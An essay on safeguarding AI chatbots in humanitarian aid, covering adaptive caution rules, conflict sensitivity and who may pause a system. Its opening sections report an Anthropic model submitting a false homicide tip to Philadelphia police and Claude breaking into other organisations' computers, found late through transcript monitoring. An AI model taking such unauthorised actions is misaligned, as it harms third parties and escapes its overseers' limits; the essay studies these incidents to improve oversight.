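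An Anthropic AI model sent a fake murder tip to Philadelphia police on 18 July, and Anthropic found out 72 days later, on 28 September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). The company told the police the following week. The tip had gone into a spam folder and never reached the police centre that checks tips, but the police still called the delay "unacceptable".

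Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). A list of forbidden actions covers only the dangers its writers foresaw. Listing the permitted changes instead, as *Task Success Is Not Enough* does, would have excluded the false tip even if nobody had foreseen it.

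Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed the tip together with other incidents, and said that the cases had "minimal real-world impact". The tip had minimal impact partly because the police site had a spam filter. Nobody complained during those 72 days because the police did not know that the tip existed.

Finding harm in a model's records is also difficult. In the summer Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what a model did, for cases of Claude breaking into other organisations' computers, and found three. The search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth break-in, from January, only in August, while gathering records to share with METR, an outside evaluator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then scanned about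 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other case as severe. Anthropic published this on 9 September, and the false tip came to light 19 days later. The company considers the tip much less severe than a break-in, so the two findings don't contradict each other, but people searching for one kind of harm can easily miss another.

An aid agency's chat logs record what people ask the chatbot, but nobody keeps a comparable record of what happens in the town. A log shows that a river family asked about food, but not that a hill family arrived after the food had gone. The hill family may never have used the chatbot, so they have no reason to blame it. Other effects, such as interpreters leaving the profession, build up slowly, and the agency may have closed the project and sent its evaluators home before these effects become visible.

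The agency can shorten the delay by checking its records on fixed dates, even if no one has complained, and by letting outsiders review them. Anthropic found the January break-in because someone else was about to read its files. For a chatbot, a local university or a group that both sides trust could review the records after staff have removed anything that would identify users.

### Adjusting caution automatically

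A computer can react to harm faster than a weekly meeting can. Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Decision Theory*, proposed a rule that adjusts how cautious a system is after each decision. Their main formula uses a number, λ, that rises as the system becomes bolder. Turned round so that a higher λ means more caution, the rule is:

- new λ = old λ + η × (loss − α)

The loss is 1 if the last decision caused harm and 0 if it didn't. α is the average rate of harm the designer will accept, and η sets how quickly the system reacts. For a chatbot, λ could control how many replies go to a moderator first.

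If α is 0.05 and η is 0.5, a harmful answer raises λ by 0.5 × (1 − 0.05), or 0.475, and a safe answer lowers it by 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.025. It therefore takes 19 safe answers to offset one harmful one, so λ stays level in the long run only if one answer in 20 does harm.

This gives the rule an unusually strong guarantee. The total change in λ is always η times the difference between the harm that happened and the harm that α allows, so if λ can rise only so far before the system becomes safe, the extra harm is limited too. Suppose λ starts at 1 and the system's next answer is safe whenever λ is 3 or more. One harmful answer adds at most 0.475, so λ can never go above 3.5. It can therefore rise by at most 2.5, and dividing that by η gives a limit of 5 harmful answers beyond what α allows. At most 10 of the first 100 answers will do harm, and at most 55 of the first 1,000.

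The proof assumes nothing about how the world behaves, so it holds even if somebody is trying to cause harm. That is attractive in a war, where people learn and change their tactics. But the guarantee covers only an average. In a simulation based on drone footage of pedestrians, Lekeufack and colleagues used the rule to steer a robot through a crowd. The robot avoided everyone when η was high enough, but when η was too low, it didn't become cautious in time and hit people.

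An average can also hide harm concentrated in one group. If 50 of 1,000 answers do harm, the rate is 5 per cent, as planned. But if hill people asked 100 of the questions and received all 50 harmful answers, their rate is 50 per cent. The agency could keep a separate λ for each language, which would make the chatbot more cautious with hill people until its answers to them improved.

The rule works only if the system learns about the harm. *Safe Decentralized Multi-Agent Control using Black-Box Predictors* (2024) notes that the true outcome can arrive after a delay, but it must still arrive. If the agency hears about only one harmful answer in five, the rule will hold the reported rate at 5 per cent while the true rate may be 25 per cent. A group that seldom complains will get a less restricted chatbot than one that complains often, even though the quieter group may be in more danger.

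A long delay in learning of harm is nearly as bad. If a chatbot gives 100 answers a day and the first news of harm arrives after 72 days, as it did at Anthropic, the rule will have counted 7,200 answers as safe and lowered λ by 180, and it will then raise λ by only 0.475. A designer can set a floor for λ, but then the floor, rather than the rule, determines its value.

The rule also needs a safe setting, which Lekeufack and colleagues say isn't guaranteed to exist and takes knowledge of the field to find. If full caution means that the chatbot says nothing, somebody may walk into danger for lack of an answer. If the agency counts that as harm, λ rises again and the chatbot says even less. If it doesn't, the chatbot looks perfectly safe while helping nobody. Passing every question to a moderator is a better form of full caution, but only if there are enough moderators to answer quickly. An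 agency loses this safe setting if it has dismissed most of its moderators to save money.

The rule is therefore useful only for questions like clinic hours, where staff can check the chatbot's answer by the next day, a wrong answer does limited damage, and a moderator can take over. Nobody would accept one harmful answer in 20 to a question such as whether a family should flee.

### How well agencies do this in practice

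Outside these narrow cases, safety depends on whether staff notice problems and act on them. Aid workers have had conflict sensitivity for about 30 years but have applied it unevenly, which should worry anyone who hopes to copy the method for AI. Since the late 1990s, Jean writes, donors and agencies have put Do No Harm into the principles of good donorship and the Sphere Standards, which set minimum levels for relief work, and have produced many tools for analysing conflicts. Yet some organisations still have no policy or routine for finding out what divides and connects the people they work with. Several evaluations have documented a habit of putting speed ahead of analysis.

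It is also unclear how much harm the method prevents when agencies do use it. The evidence is mostly cases in which a team found and fixed a problem, like the pipe sockets. Agencies have good reason to report these successes, while harms that nobody noticed go unreported. Comparing similar programmes with and without the method would help, but the agencies that choose to use it are probably more careful anyway.

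Managers have little incentive to delay a launch as a precaution. Waiting a month to find moderators from both groups means missing the donor's targets, and managers who launch on time will rarely have to answer for a quarrel at the market a year later. Jean reports that even before the latest aid cuts, agencies often cited tight budgets to justify rushing the design of a project, leaving no time for proper analysis or for talking to the people affected.

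Donors could change this more easily than agencies. They can pay for the analysis and monitoring through a budget line reserved for them. They can also promise to keep paying salaries while a service is paused for safety reasons. Otherwise an agency that finds a problem has to choose between hiding it and dismissing its staff.

Critics also say that conflict sensitivity has become a form to fill in. *Aid for Peace* (2007), by the peace researcher Thania Paffenholz and Luc Reychler, sets out a rival method in which a team first works out what a country needs to become peaceful, and then what a programme can contribute. A team that starts from its own programme can complete every step without asking whether the programme matters. However, a driver or a water engineer can use Do No Harm immediately, much more easily than a plan for national peace.

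One way to tell whether an analysis is more than paperwork is to check whether it ever changed a decision. In Signpost's pilot, a poor result stopped the IRC from letting the AI answer alone. An agency could publish how many AI projects it reviewed each year and how many it changed, delayed or dropped. If it reviewed 40 and all went ahead as planned, the reviews were probably a formality.

A harsher objection is that the method avoids politics. Mark Duffield argued in *Global Governance and the New Wars* (2001) that aid had become one of the ways rich countries try to manage and reshape unstable ones. If so, an agency that works on the details of its programme may only be helping a harmful system run more smoothly. Jean gives the example of Gaza, where some of the governments that pay for aid also give military and financial support to the war. An agency cannot fix that by adjusting details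 such as the size of a pipe.

Do No Harm covers power, since legitimization is one of its five patterns. In eastern Ukraine after 2014, for example, agencies knew that people might see aid to separatist areas as support for the authorities there, and tried to manage that impression. But the method helps most with choices that an agency controls, and much less when the problem is who pays for the aid. Jean cites the ethicist Hugo Slim, who argues that resisting an unjust policy can be compatible with Do No Harm. An agency can fix its own programme while condemning a blockade, at some risk to its access.

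The objection applies to chatbots as well. Signpost's safety standard forbids political statements, which is sensible for a service that must work under several governments. But even a carefully worded chatbot can be part of a policy that its users hate, if the government that pays for it also keeps them from crossing a border. Better wording won't solve that problem, so the agency has to decide whether to take the money.

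### Who may refuse or stop a system

Annan points out that refugees and others caught up in a crisis are less able than anyone else to turn down an AI tool, challenge its mistakes or stop using it. Aid organisations' rules for AI deal with this in different ways.

The UN system's 2022 principles for the ethical use of AI require that the organisation's staff be able to decide whether to use a system and to override its decisions. Staff may not leave decisions about life and death to it. The International Committee of the Red Cross gives more weight to the individual, and its handbook on data protection in humanitarian work includes a right to object to the use of one's personal data. The International Rescue Committee, a charity, says it builds nothing that a person cannot audit or override. *SAFE AI* (McElhinney and Tjalve) offers a framework that any aid organisation can adopt, with a "transparency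 card" and a checklist to complete before taking on a system.

These powers are less useful if nobody has been named to use them. An organisation may have the right to override a chatbot but be unable to do so because the only person with the password is asleep in another time zone. The individual's right to object is also poorly suited to preventing harm between groups. A hill family can withdraw its own data, but it can't use that right to stop a service that gives river families a head start. Neither the UN principles nor the Red Cross handbook lets a community halt a system for damaging relations with neighbouring communities.

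An agency can fill these gaps in its own plan for a service. The plan should make it easy to stop only the part that has gone wrong, so that people keep the rest. It might look like this:

| Step | Who can order it | What users get in the meantime |
|---|---|---|
| Block one topic | Any moderator | An answer from a person |
| Put one language back under full review | The local manager | Slower answers that a person has checked |
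| Pause the whole service | The local manager, or a panel with members from both groups | A phone line, printed notices and radio announcements |
| Close it for good | The country director, after hearing both groups | A handover to a local service |

The people nearest to the harm should be able to stop the service immediately, without anyone else's approval. More people should have to agree before it restarts, including some from the group that was harmed. One side might use the panel to switch off a service that mainly helps the other. The agency can limit this risk by letting the panel order a pause of a few days, during which it has to investigate and publish what it finds.

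How quickly an agency should stop an AI system depends on the harm. If someone has stolen the chat logs or the chatbot is sending families down a dangerous road, the agency should switch it off within minutes. If the system has put interpreters out of work, switching it off overnight would leave patients with no interpretation at all. The agency would do better to rehire the interpreters first, then reduce the AI's share of the work month by month.

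An aid agency should also write down beforehand what would allow a restart. After the false police tip, Anthropic cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour. That condition is clear, though Anthropic itself decides when it has been met. Anthropic could wait because nobody outside the company depended on those tests. From the first day, an aid agency will be under pressure to restart, often from the system's users.

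The agency can rehearse the plan by turning the chatbot off for an afternoon on a quiet day, with advance warning, and counting how many people reach the phone line and in which language. If river families get through but hill families don't, the agency finds out while the clinic is open and the roads are safe. After closing the service for good, it should keep the account running for a few weeks with a message in both languages about where to go instead, because some families share a phone and others get a signal only on market day.
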